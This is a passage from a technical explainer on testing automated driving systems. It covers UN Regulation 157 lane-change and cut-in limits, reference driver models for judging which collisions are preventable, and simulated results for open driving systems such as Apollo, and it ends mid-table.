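The 2025 paper also sets an upper limit on the rear gap in useful test cases. Above that limit, the ego vehicle would reach the merge point first even without changing speed, and Li and colleagues call the case irrelevant. For Apollo at 10 m/s and 17.3 m from the merge point, the lower limit is 35.6 m and the upper limit is 38.4 m. A tester who varied the rear gap in steps of 5 m could miss this window, which is less than 3 m wide. The critical case from the 2024 paper, at 95.1 m, is far outside it. Anyone comparing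 results from the two papers needs to check which definition of the critical gap each result uses.

### What the law allows a car to do to the vehicle behind

Regulators have also had to decide who brakes, and how hard. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The version in force since January 2023 also allows these systems to change lanes.

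The system must aim not to make an approaching vehicle slow down at all, particularly if the lane change isn't urgent. Where traffic makes some braking necessary, and national traffic rules don't say anything more specific, the regulation sets three limits:

- The approaching vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3.0 m/s².
- Its braking starts 0.4 s after the ego vehicle begins to cross the lane marking, or 1.4 s in some cases.
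- The distance between the two vehicles must never fall below what the ego vehicle travels in 1.0 s.

The shorter delay applies if the ego vehicle has been moving sideways towards the marking for at least a second, with its sensors covering the full width of the approaching vehicle. By then, the approaching driver has had at least a second to notice the movement.

The regulation gives these limits in words. If both vehicles hold their speed until the braking begins, they amount to a minimum distance of

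$$S = (v_a - v_e)\,t + \frac{(v_a - v_e)^2}{2 \times 3.0} + v_e \times 1.0$$

where $t$ is the delay. The first term is the distance the approaching vehicle gains before its driver brakes, the second is what it gains while slowing to the ego vehicle's speed, and the third is the distance that must remain.

In the earlier lane change, the ego vehicle travels at 10 m/s and the arriving vehicle at 80 km/h, a difference of 12.2 m/s. With a delay of 0.4 s, the terms are 4.9 m, 24.9 m and 10.0 m, which add up to a legal minimum of 39.8 m.

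| Ego speed, with the approaching vehicle at 80 km/h | Minimum distance, 0.4 s delay | Minimum distance, 1.4 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 61.3 m | 78.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 39.8 m | 52.0 m |
| 15 m/s | 26.6 m | 33.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 21.7 m | 23.9 m |

These distances are measured from the back of the ego vehicle to the front of the approaching one, when the ego vehicle starts to cross the lane marking. The rear gap in the critical case is measured earlier, and to the merge point. For a 4.5 m long car, the legal minimum of 39.8 m corresponds to a rear gap of about 74 m, compared with 89.5 m in the 2024 method.

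The legal distance is shorter because it is calculated for an ego vehicle that keeps moving. The approaching vehicle only has to slow to 10 m/s, whereas the 2024 method gives it enough room to stop. At 5 m/s the legal distance is no longer shorter, because the approaching vehicle has to lose most of its speed anyway, and 3.0 m/s² is much gentler than the braking used to calculate Apollo's 59.5 m.

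The difference matters if the ego vehicle then has to stop for something ahead. Suppose it changes lanes at 10 m/s with the legal minimum of 39.8 m behind it and stops over the next 17.3 m. The approaching driver, after a delay of 0.4 s, would have to brake at about 5.1 m/s² to avoid hitting it. The regulation treats braking above 5.0 m/s² by the systems it covers as an emergency manoeuvre. To reduce this risk, it limits the ego vehicle's braking to 2 m/s² during a lane change into a regular traffic lane. If the vehicle behind is still too close afterwards, the system may not increase its braking for at least 2 s. Exceptions apply when a collision is imminent or the car is making an emergency stop because its driver hasn't taken over.

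The United Nations regulation sets a minimum following distance at speeds up to 60 km/h. At 10 m/s, this distance is 13.6 m, less than the 17.3 m in the critical case. It is meant for a moving vehicle ahead, but the system must always be able to stop behind a stationary one too.

#### When the car is stopping itself, or sees nobody

If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, or something serious fails, the system stops the car. The limits are looser if it has to change lanes to reach the hard shoulder. The approaching vehicle may have to brake at up to 3.7 m/s². If the ego vehicle has been indicating for at least 3 s and drifting towards the marking for at least 1 s, in full view of the sensors, the calculation allows the approaching vehicle no delay before it brakes. The remaining distance can fall to what the ego vehicle travels in half a second if it is moving towards a slower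 lane or the hard shoulder. In the same example, the minimum drops from 39.8 m to about 25 m. The regulation allows more disturbance to the vehicle behind because leaving a failing car in a live lane is also dangerous.

If the system detects no approaching vehicle, it must assume that one is just beyond its rear sensor range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. A car following a lorry at 80 km/h on a motorway with a 130 km/h limit would have to allow for a vehicle at 160 km/h. With a 0.4 s delay, the minimum distance is about 113 m. If the car's rear sensors have a shorter range than that, it must not pull out, even if the road is empty.

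This is stricter than the assumption in the critical case, where unseen vehicles keep to the speed limit. It is also more realistic, since many drivers exceed the limit.

#### Systems that assist a driver

Regulation No. 79 covers steering equipment, including functions that change lanes while a human driver remains in charge. It has its own formula for the critical distance to a vehicle behind. Germany proposed amending the regulation, arguing that the formula did not account for how the vehicles move and so required gaps that are rare in some traffic. Under the proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as superseded, each manufacturer could use its own formula as long as the safety principle stayed the same.

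The objection also applies to Regulation 157. In the dense traffic described earlier, with a vehicle every 2 s at 80 km/h, there is about 40 m between the back of one vehicle and the front of the next. A car at 10 m/s needs 39.8 m behind it plus its own length, so it can't legally enter that traffic until it speeds up.

Amendment text on Law Insider requires this kind of assisted lane-change function to detect vehicles at least 55 m behind in the next lane, with a motorcycle as the test vehicle. By Regulation 157's calculation, a car at 80 km/h with 55 m of clear lane behind it could pull out in front of a vehicle travelling at up to about 126 km/h. Many vehicles on a motorway go faster than that, so the driver still has to look.

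United Nations Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible for watching the road and controlling the vehicle. If one of these systems misjudges a gap, the driver may still correct the mistake, whereas an automated driving system has to judge the gap correctly without a driver's help.

### Which quantities matter most

The required rear gap depends more on what the arriving driver is expected to do than on any measurement. In the lane change at 10 m/s, changing that expectation alone raises the gap from 30.0 m to 89.5 m. Autoware, another open-source driving system that Li and colleagues tested, is far more cautious. Its lane-change formula allows for the arriving vehicle to travel for 3 s and then brake at only 1 m/s², so it requires about 263 m at the same speeds.

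With that assumption fixed, the next quantity to consider is the arriving vehicle's speed. The table starts from the 89.5 m rear gap and makes one quantity at a time 10% less favourable.

| Quantity changed | Extra rear gap needed |
|---|---|
| Arriving vehicle's speed, from 80 to 88 km/h | 13.3 m |
| Arriving vehicle's braking distance, from 59.5 to 65.5 m | 6.0 m |
| Ego vehicle's speed, from 10 to 9 m/s | 3.3 m |
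| Distance to the new lane, from 13.5 to 14.9 m | 3.0 m |

A faster approaching vehicle covers more ground while the ego vehicle is moving over, and then needs longer to stop. A driving system that underestimates that vehicle's speed by 10% therefore makes a bigger mistake than one that is 10% wrong about its own manoeuvre.

The ego vehicle's acceleration has no effect in the lane-change test because the vehicle holds its speed. In a merge, acceleration matters mainly when the car has stopped. Autoware accelerates at no more than 1 m/s², half of Apollo's limit. From 10 m/s, both systems need about 1.8 s to cover 20 m. From a standstill, Apollo needs 5.0 s and Autoware needs 6.8 s. A car at 80 km/h travels 40 m in that extra 1.8 s.

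The front vehicle's speed matters most for the front gap. A lane change at 20 m/s needs a gap of 50.0 m if the front vehicle is standing still. If the front vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and can't stop any faster than Apollo, it will cover 31.7 m before stopping, so the ego vehicle would need about 18 m plus an allowance for reaction time. The ego vehicle's speed matters next most, and an increase from 10 to 11 m/s adds about 2.6 m to the gap.

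### What the formulas leave out

*Sideways movement* is represented only by the fixed distance of 13.5 m, which a car covers in 0.68 s at 20 m/s. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane is 0.85 m from the marking, and would have to accelerate sideways at about 3.7 m/s² to reach it in that time. Under the United Nations regulation, systems should aim for no more than 1 m/s². At that rate, the car takes 1.3 s to reach the marking whatever its forward speed, and the rear gap is about 88 m at every speed in the lane-change table. The rule that a slower car needs more room behind therefore depends partly on the choice of a fixed distance. The legal formula also requires more room behind a slower car, but because the vehicle behind has to lose more speed.

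The 2024 formula also omits reaction time, so the arriving vehicle starts braking the instant the ego vehicle reaches the merge point. At 80 km/h, each second of delay would add 22.2 m.

*Road friction* affects every braking distance, and the published values hold only if the tyres can deliver 6 m/s². If a slippery road limited braking to 3 m/s², a stop from 80 km/h would take about 91 m, and the rear gap in the 10 m/s lane change would grow from 89.5 m to about 121 m. The United Nations regulation requires the system to lower its maximum speed when the car can't brake at 5 m/s². The ego vehicle can adjust its speed to suit its own braking, but it can't tell how good the tyres are on the car behind.

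*Slope* changes both braking and acceleration, by about 0.5 m/s² for a 5% gradient. On a downhill main road, the arriving vehicle needs longer to stop. On an uphill slip road, a heavily loaded car that can accelerate at 2 m/s² on the level may lose a quarter of that.

*Hidden vehicles* around bends or behind walls can be accounted for by assuming that one is just out of sight. That assumption doesn't cover a car in the far lane of a three-lane road, which may move into the same gap from the other side. The United Nations regulation requires the system to consider that car's movement and whether it is indicating. If the system can't see the indicators, it must generally wait unless it can tell from the other car's movement that their paths won't conflict.

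*Sensor range* also limits when a car can change lanes. At 5 m/s, a lane change needs a rear gap of 119.5 m, so a car that can see only 100 m behind can't confirm the gap and has to wait, even if the road is empty. At 10 m/s, it needs only 89.5 m, so speeding up in its own lane may be the only way for the car to change lanes.

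## Cut-ins and the question of which collisions were avoidable

In a cut-in, the other driver chooses the gap, and braking can't always prevent a collision. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s when a car doing 15 m/s moves into its lane 5 m ahead. Even if the ego vehicle reacts instantly and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs a gap of 8.3 m to slow to the other car's speed without hitting it.

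Under the rule that the vehicle whose front end struck the other is at fault, the driving system would fail for this collision. But if testers ignored every collision that began with another vehicle's lane change, a system that never braked for cut-ins would pass. A pass mark therefore needs a rule for which collisions were avoidable.

Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compare ways for a regulator to set such a standard. They work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and designed one of the models described below. A regulator could set a target for the overall crash rate, but manufacturers would find it very hard to prove in advance that they had met it. Checking whether a system handles a defined set of situations is easier, but doesn't show how many crashes it would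 prevent. UN Regulation 157 mainly takes the second approach.

### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations regulation requires the system to avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in if

$$TTC > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the closing speed in m/s and the TTC is in seconds. The first term is for braking at 6 m/s². While the ego vehicle slows to the other vehicle's speed, the gap shrinks by $v_{rel}^2/12$ metres, and dividing that distance by the closing speed gives $v_{rel}/12$ seconds. The remaining 0.35 s is for recognising the danger and building up the braking.

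At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the threshold is 1.67 + 0.35 = 2.02 s, or a gap of 40.3 m. A car travelling at 108 km/h must therefore avoid hitting a car that cuts in at 36 km/h if the gap is longer.

| Closing speed | TTC threshold | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 2.85 s | 85.5 m |

The rule uses the TTC at the moment the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking. It applies only if the vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before then. A 1.8 m wide car in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has to move about 1.15 m sideways to reach this point. At a steady sideways speed above about 1.6 m/s, it gets there in less than 0.72 s, so the rule doesn't apply.

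The rule also assumes that the other vehicle is slower than the ego vehicle and keeps its forward speed, so it does not cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes. Another clause requires the system to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in closer than the minimum following distance. Outside these conditions, the system still may not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy. A general clause also requires it to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

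The formula does little to reward anticipating a cut-in. Its 0.35 s starts only when the other vehicle's wheel is 0.3 m over the marking. By then that vehicle has been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 s, and a careful driver would often have started to slow down.

### Three simulated drivers

An annex to the regulation includes two reference driver models as guidance on which collisions are preventable. A tester runs the simulated driver through the same cut-in as the driving system. If the simulated driver avoids a collision, that collision counts as preventable, and the driving system should avoid it too. The models are a minimum standard, since under the regulation driving systems should also prevent some collisions that a human couldn't.

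The third model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, comes from Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye. Researchers often compare it with the regulation's two models. All three simulated drivers brake in response to a cut-in and don't steer around the other vehicle.

#### The competent and careful driver

The regulation calls this "Performance model 1". The simulated driver responds in stages:

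1. It ignores sideways movement of up to 0.375 m from the centre of the other vehicle's lane, because drivers normally wander that much.
2. Once the other vehicle goes beyond that, the simulated driver takes 0.4 s to recognise a cut-in.
3. It takes another 0.75 s to start braking.
4. It brakes only if the TTC is no more than 2 s. The braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

The 2 s limit causes problems at high speed. If the closing speed is above about 26 m/s, the simulated driver crashes however early it notices the other vehicle, because braking at 7.6 m/s² from a TTC of 2 s is too late. The regulation's sample results for this model cover speeds up to 60 km/h, where closing speeds are much lower, but the regulation now allows systems to drive at up to 130 km/h.

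#### The Fuzzy Safety Model

Mattas and colleagues designed this model, which became "Performance model 2" in an amendment. It can brake gently before a situation becomes an emergency. "Fuzzy" refers to fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly unsafe, with a value between 0 and 1.

The model first checks whether the two vehicles' paths will conflict. It compares the time the other vehicle needs to reach the ego vehicle's side with the time the ego vehicle needs to pass it completely, plus 0.1 s. If the ego vehicle will pass in time, the model does nothing.

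Otherwise, it calculates two danger values from the gap. The *proactive* value measures whether the ego vehicle could stop if the other vehicle suddenly braked at 7 m/s². Its two limits are

$$d_{safe} = 0.75v_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2 \times 4} - \frac{v_c^2}{2 \times 7} + 2 \qquad d_{unsafe} = 0.75v_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2 \times 6} - \frac{v_c^2}{2 \times 7}$$

where $v_e$ is the ego vehicle's speed and $v_c$ is the speed of the vehicle cutting in. The 0.75 s is reaction time, and the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² in the first formula (comfortable braking) and 6 m/s² in the second (maximum braking). After subtracting a 2 m margin from the gap, the model sets the value to 0 if the result is above $d_{safe}$ and to 1 if it is below $d_{unsafe}$. Between the limits, the value rises steadily as the gap shrinks.

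The *critical* value measures whether the ego vehicle could slow to the other vehicle's speed in time. If the ego vehicle is at a steady speed, the limits are

$$d_{safe} = 0.75v_{rel} + \frac{v_{rel}^2}{2 \times 4} \qquad d_{unsafe} = 0.75v_{rel} + \frac{v_{rel}^2}{2 \times 6}$$

When the proactive value alone is above 0, the model brakes at up to 4 m/s², in proportion to that value. When the critical value is above 0, it brakes at 4 to 6 m/s². In both cases, braking starts 0.75 s after the model identifies the risk.

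#### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

This model is a set of rules meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash. It defines a safe distance ahead and a safe distance to the side, and requires a response only when both are too short. The safe distance ahead is

$$d = v_e\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_e + a\rho)^2}{2b_e} - \frac{v_c^2}{2b_c}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reaction time, $a$ is the ego vehicle's maximum possible acceleration during that time, and $b_e$ and $b_c$ are the braking rates of the ego vehicle and the other vehicle. Mattas and colleagues used 0.75 s for $\rho$, 3 m/s² for $a$, and 6 m/s² for both braking rates. The safe distance to the side grows with the speed at which the vehicles move towards each other. The model either brakes hard or doesn't brake at all.

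### One cut-in, different verdicts

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a car in the next lane at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The other car is 23 m ahead when it starts to move sideways into the ego vehicle's lane at 0.8 m/s. Both cars are 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long, and each starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane.

The competent and careful driver waits 0.47 s for the other car to leave its normal wandering zone, then takes 0.4 s to recognise the cut-in and 0.75 s to start braking. After these 1.62 s, the gap is down to 6.8 m. The car needs 9.5 m to slow to the other car's speed, so it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 6 m/s, and the collision counts as unpreventable.

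The Fuzzy Safety Model detects a conflict as soon as the other car starts to move across, because that car would reach the ego vehicle's side in 2.1 s and the ego vehicle would need 3.2 s to get past. Braking starts after 0.75 s, with 15.5 m left. Comfortable braking at 4 m/s² would take about 14.1 m, so there is no collision and the case is classed as preventable.

| Rule or model | Time until braking starts | Gap at that point | Verdict |
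|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation's TTC formula | – | – | The system need not avoid it: TTC is 0.86 s and the threshold is 1.18 s |
| Competent and careful driver | 1.62 s | 6.8 m | Unpreventable |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0.75 s | 15.5 m | Preventable |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0.75 s | 15.5 m | Preventable |

The first simulated driver crashes despite its stronger brakes because it starts braking 0.87 s later than the second. The regulation has no rule for choosing between its two models when they disagree, so whether a collision counts against a driving system could depend on which model is used.

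Early braking can also cause a collision. Suppose a slower vehicle is only just ahead of the ego vehicle and drifts across gradually. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed, it may be past before the other vehicle reaches its path. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, worked out that this happens when

$$v_{side} < \frac{d_{side} \times v_{rel}}{d + \text{length of both vehicles}}$$

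where $v_{side}$ is the other vehicle's sideways speed, $d_{side}$ is the sideways distance between the vehicles and $d$ is the gap ahead. With 1.6 m between them, a closing speed of 40 km/h, a 10 m gap and two 5 m vehicles, the limit is 0.89 m/s. In some of these cases, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety brakes anyway and a collision follows that wouldn't have happened at a constant speed. The first check in the Fuzzy Safety Model is there to prevent this.

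Alms and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Centre, also ran the models through a grid of simulated cut-ins, using code adapted from the Joint Research Centre. The competent and careful driver collided in 25% of the low-speed cases and 27% of the high-speed ones. A simulated car that braked according to the TTC formula collided in 15% and 21%, the Fuzzy Safety Model in 6% and 12%, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 5% and 10%. A grid gives rare and common cut-ins the same weight, so these aren't crash rates for real traffic, but they do show how much the choice of model matters. At low speeds, using the competent and careful driver as the standard would excuse more than four times as many collisions as using the Fuzzy Safety Model.

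### How the models compare with real drivers

Mattas and colleagues tested the models on drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings contained 99 severe cut-ins, where the TTC fell to 5 s or less. The drivers avoided a collision in every one, so a good model should classify all 99 as preventable. The Fuzzy Safety Model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety did so. The competent and careful driver model got 9 wrong, and the TTC formula got 14 wrong. In those cases, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s², because they had seen the cut-in coming and slowed down early.

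Some of the competent and careful driver's 9 errors could come from a difference in how long it takes to recognise a cut-in. The regulation allows 0.4 s for this step. Mattas and colleagues describe it as a fixed sideways distance of 0.72 m, which matches 0.4 s only if the other vehicle moves across at 1.8 m/s. At 0.8 m/s it takes 0.9 s, so their simulated driver reacts half a second later than the one in the regulation.

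The researchers also checked for unnecessary braking, using 243,897 pairs of vehicles that drove in neighbouring lanes and never crossed the marking. The Fuzzy Safety Model slowed down in 15,782 of them, or 6.5%. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety did so in 786, the competent and careful driver in 3 and the TTC formula in none. The Fuzzy Safety Model's braking was mostly gentle, and the real drivers had slowed at some point in 78% of the pairs, though often for other reasons. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety braked much harder.

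#### Thirty-eight near-crashes

The motorway recordings contained no crashes, and few of the cut-ins were emergencies. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested the regulation's two models on near-crashes instead. The near-crashes came from SHRP2, a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years.

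A search of the SHRP2 database found 685 cut-in events, only three of which were crashes. An earlier project reviewed 209 near-crashes and kept 51, leaving out events such as those in which the driver was distracted, steered to safety or was moving very slowly. Olleja and colleagues then removed 13 more, mostly because the video was poor or a vehicle was hidden, which left 38.

They marked the other vehicle's position in the video by hand to reconstruct its path. They then removed the human driver's response by holding the ego vehicle's speed constant from the moment the driver had begun to brake. Each model drove the ego vehicle through this altered version, while the other vehicle followed its recorded path. With no response from the ego vehicle, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

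| Result in the 38 near-crashes | Competent and careful driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a collision | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and collided | 3 | 0 |
| Didn't brake, and no collision followed | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The competent and careful driver model crashed in three events where ordinary people had avoided a collision. In all three, the other vehicle cut in quickly. The model's delays are the same for a slow drift as for a sudden swerve, whereas people react faster when a situation is urgent.

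The crash figures are imprecise because only 24 events needed a response. Three collisions in 24 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 32%, and the Fuzzy Safety Model could have a true rate of around 10% despite having no collisions. The timing results are more reliable because they use nearly all the events and the differences were statistically significant for both models.

Olleja and colleagues concluded that the first model was neither competent nor careful and that the second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, might be too careful. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked more than 2 s before the human driver in five events, including one in which it braked for a vehicle still two lanes away.

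A model that brakes at the first drift could make a test too strict. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its lane, and two seconds later swerves into the next one. The model has already dropped back by the time of the swerve, so it avoids a collision. A driving system that collides would fail the test, even though a careful human might have crashed too.

In the worked example, however, the Fuzzy Safety Model starts braking when the other car is still 0.25 m short of the lane marking, close to the 0.23 m at which drivers in the near-crashes typically braked. The competent and careful driver doesn't brake until the other car is about 0.45 m over the marking. For an ordinary cut-in like this one, "preventable" seems the better verdict.

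#### Whether the drivers were a fair standard

Whether the Fuzzy Safety Model is too careful also depends on how careful the volunteers were. Two-thirds of them were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed US drivers. The preprint *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes the sample as probably average or worse. If so, a careful driver should brake earlier than these people did, as the Fuzzy Safety Model does.

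The published version is less definite. It notes that SHRP2 identified near-crashes largely from harsh braking or steering, and so may have missed drivers who never reacted, which would bias the sample towards safer drivers.

The researchers also changed their advice on timing. In the preprint, they recommended that driving systems generally react at the same time as the reference driver. In the published paper, they accept that a system may react at a different time and still be safe, for instance because it can steer as well as brake. This is closer to the view of Mattas and colleagues, who use the model only to decide which collisions a system must avoid and let the manufacturer decide how to avoid them.

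#### Proposed improvements

In a 2025 paper, Olleja and colleagues recommend making reference drivers respond to urgency, for example by accounting for the other vehicle's sideways speed. They also suggest considering a model from the self-driving company Waymo, in which the simulated driver reacts when another vehicle does something surprising. In a 2026 doctoral thesis, Olleja proposed defining the start of a lane change by both sideways speed and position.

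In *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Talluri, Madsen and Weidl (2025) added a different kind of model to the Joint Research Centre's code for comparison. Their model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which updates its probability estimates as new observations arrive.

Better models will also need more data on how people respond. Track experiments in León, Spain, recorded the timing and spacing of dangerous cut-ins for this purpose, according to Digital Mobility Lab's *A critical cut-in unfolds on the CTAG test track* (2025).

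### How the description of a cut-in changes the verdict

Even with a fixed reference driver, the verdict can depend on how the tester describes the other vehicle's movement. De Gelder and Op den Camp showed this by simulating motorway cut-ins. They made 3,620 runs with each of four models, including a car that braked according to the TTC formula. In the first set of runs, the other vehicle moved exactly as in the recording.

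| Failures in 3,620 runs | Collision | TTC of 1 s or less | Brake threat number of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC formula | 349 | 2,249 | 2,481 |
| Competent and careful driver | 538 | 457 | 677 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 205 | 476 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 266 | 157 | 329 |

The TTC formula has the second-lowest number of collisions but by far the most failures on the other two criteria. It makes the car brake at the last moment, so many runs end in near misses.

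It also had fewer collisions than the Fuzzy Safety Model, the reverse of what Alms and colleagues found on their grid. One likely reason is that de Gelder and Op den Camp included headways as short as 0.2 s. A cut-in that close leaves little time to anticipate, so a car that reaches full braking after 0.35 s does better than one that waits 0.75 s. The ranking of the models therefore depends on which cut-ins the tester includes.

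De Gelder and Op den Camp then repeated the runs with seven simplified descriptions of each cut-in. One was the three-speed version described earlier, modelled on the regulation. Another added the other vehicle's average acceleration or braking. Two treated the lane change as instantaneous. The last three used a mathematical method to compress the recorded movement into three, four or five numbers, and also included the ego vehicle's speed and the duration of the lane change.

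For each description, they checked whether the same runs failed as with the full recording. *Recall* is the share of the original failures that the simplified version reproduces. *Precision* is the share of the simplified version's failures that were also failures originally. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F1 = 2 \times \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall} + \text{precision}}$$

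Suppose 100 runs fail with the full recording and 120 fail with the simplified version, including 80 of the original 100. Recall is then 80%, precision is 67% and the F1 score is 0.73. The failure count is only 20% too high, but the simplified test has missed 20 real failures and added 40 false ones.

Adding acceleration to the three speeds improved the scores. Treating the lane change as instantaneous generally made them much worse, because the ego vehicle had less time to react and failed runs it had originally passed. The compressed descriptions with four or five numbers generally scored best. The ideal description depended on the driver model and the pass criterion.

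Each number added to a description makes it harder to cover all the combinations and to estimate how often each one occurs in traffic. De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore don't recommend one description for every test. They propose that future amendments to the regulation require a justification for the description used that takes into account the driving system, the type of scenario and the measure of safety. They also suggest replaying some recorded cut-ins unchanged, which would show when a simplified description was no longer adequate.

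### Grading cut-ins by difficulty

After deciding which cut-ins are avoidable, authorities must still choose which ones to test. Manufacturers could tune their systems to pass if the tests always used the same few, but if authorities could choose any avoidable cut-in, one system might get a harder set than another. Mattas and colleagues therefore proposed using the Fuzzy Safety Model to grade cut-ins by difficulty.

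Each cut-in's grade depends on the highest danger values reached during a simulated run. A cut-in is difficult if the critical value goes above 0.9, easy if the proactive value stays below 0.85, and medium otherwise. The worked example would be difficult, because its critical value reaches 1 just before braking starts.

The lowest TTC in a run would be a poor substitute. The competent and careful driver doesn't brake until the TTC is down to 2 s, so even fairly easy cut-ins look dangerous. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, by contrast, brakes so early and so hard that some cut-ins where a collision is barely avoidable look easy.

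The Joint Research Centre later tried the grading in physical cut-in tests. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) reported that the tests were feasible and that the model sorted avoidable cut-ins effectively by difficulty. They see the grading as a way to cover varied and demanding traffic with a limited number of tests, including tests outside Regulation 157. The grades could help an authority give each system a comparable mix of cut-ins. But they don't settle which cut-ins should count as avoidable, because the same model is used to decide that, and any excess caution in it would also affect the grades.

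## What eight open driving systems did

In a critical case, the tester has already calculated that a safe manoeuvre exists, which largely settles whether a collision was avoidable. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems this way.

The 2024 tests covered four modular systems: Apollo 8.0, Autoware.universe 1.0, and the drivers built into two simulators, Carla 0.9.15 and LGSVL 2021.3. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) then tested the end-to-end systems InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. MILE's neural network produces steering, acceleration and braking commands directly. In the other three, the network plans a path and a conventional controller follows it. InterFuser also has a safety module that adjusts the car's speed to the vehicles around it, and LMDrive uses a large language model to interpret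 sensor data.

### The two sets of tests

The results come in grids, each covering one system, one manoeuvre and one starting speed. The rear gap varies by row and the front gap by column, and each cell gives the verdict for that pair of gaps.

| | Modular systems (2024) | End-to-end systems (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting speeds in merges | 0, 5, 10 and 15 m/s | 0 and 4 m/s |
| Starting speeds in lane changes | 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s | 4 m/s |
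| Rear gaps | 0 to 320 m | 0 to 40 m, or up to 520 m if the car always waited |
| Front gaps | 0 to 320 m | 0 to 520 m |
| Verdicts recorded per case | 1 | 5 |

The end-to-end systems needed much shorter gaps because they were slow. On an open road, LMDrive and MILE reached 6.5 m/s (about 23 km/h), InterFuser 5 m/s and Transfuser only 4 m/s. The arriving vehicle ran the same software as the ego vehicle, so it was slow too. When InterFuser changes lanes at 4 m/s, it takes 3.4 s to travel the 13.5 m to the new lane. An arriving vehicle at 5 m/s covers 16.9 m in that time and needs another 2.3 m to stop, so the critical rear gap is 19.2 m. Apollo's critical rear gap at 5 m/s, with traffic at 80 km/h, was 119.5 m.

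The modular systems had an easier task in one respect, because the simulator gave Apollo and Autoware the positions of the other vehicles, while the end-to-end systems had to work from simulated sensor data. Failure to detect other vehicles therefore can't explain the mistakes Apollo and Autoware made.

Li and colleagues also had to add verdicts for the end-to-end systems, because some of them drove off the road or took a different route from the one they were given. None of the modular systems had done either.

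### A grid in which more room made things worse

One of Apollo's merge grids shows why a few spot checks can mislead. The ego vehicle is standing at the merge point, and the speed limit on the main road is 80 km/h. These are three neighbouring rows from the grid that Li and colleagues published, with similar columns combined:

| Rear gap | Front gap 0 m | 5 to 30 m | 35 to 85 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
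| 85 m | Waited | Waited | Waited | Waited |
| 90 m | Waited | Went safely | Waited | Collided |
| 95 m | Waited | Went safely | Went safely | Went safely |

Apollo's behavior in the top and bottom rows makes sense. At a rear gap of 85 m, it always waited, and at 95 m, it pulled out safely once there was a little room ahead. At 90 m, it pulled out safely when the front gap was 5 to 30 m, waited when it was 35 to 85 m, and crashed in all eight tests with front gaps from 90 to 320 m. Each time, the front of the ego vehicle hit the arriving vehicle. The ego vehicle had been standing still, so it could have avoided each crash by waiting.

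Part of the pattern makes sense because the arriving vehicle also has to stop behind the stationary front vehicle, which takes 59.5 m from 80 km/h. If the front vehicle is 20 m past the merge point, the arriving vehicle must start braking about 40 m before that point, which gives Apollo more time to pull out. If the front vehicle is farther ahead, the arriving vehicle can pass the merge point faster, so it may be sensible for Apollo to wait.

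This doesn't explain the collisions. When the front gap is longer than 59.5 m, the arriving vehicle doesn't have to brake for the front vehicle before the merge point. A front gap of 90 m should therefore be no more dangerous than one of 85 m, but Apollo waited at 85 m and drove into the other car at 90 m.

The example also shows a problem with the 2024 method. When the arriving vehicle drives itself, a longer front gap also changes how that vehicle behaves, so the case with more room isn't simply an easier version of the same case. The later definition of a test case avoids this by fixing the arriving vehicle's movement in advance.

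In this row, the system merged safely with a 20 m front gap, waited safely at 80 m, and collided at 90 m. A tester who tried only one of the first two gaps would have had no reason to suspect the collision.

### Four kinds of failure

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues brought together the eight sets of results and sorted the failures into categories. The category of a failure affects what a tester can conclude about untested cases.

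| Category | What the car does | Effect on the inference from hard cases to easier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Transition failure | Crashes at gaps close to where it switches from waiting to going | The inference can still hold. The tester looks for the shortest gap above which every run is safe |
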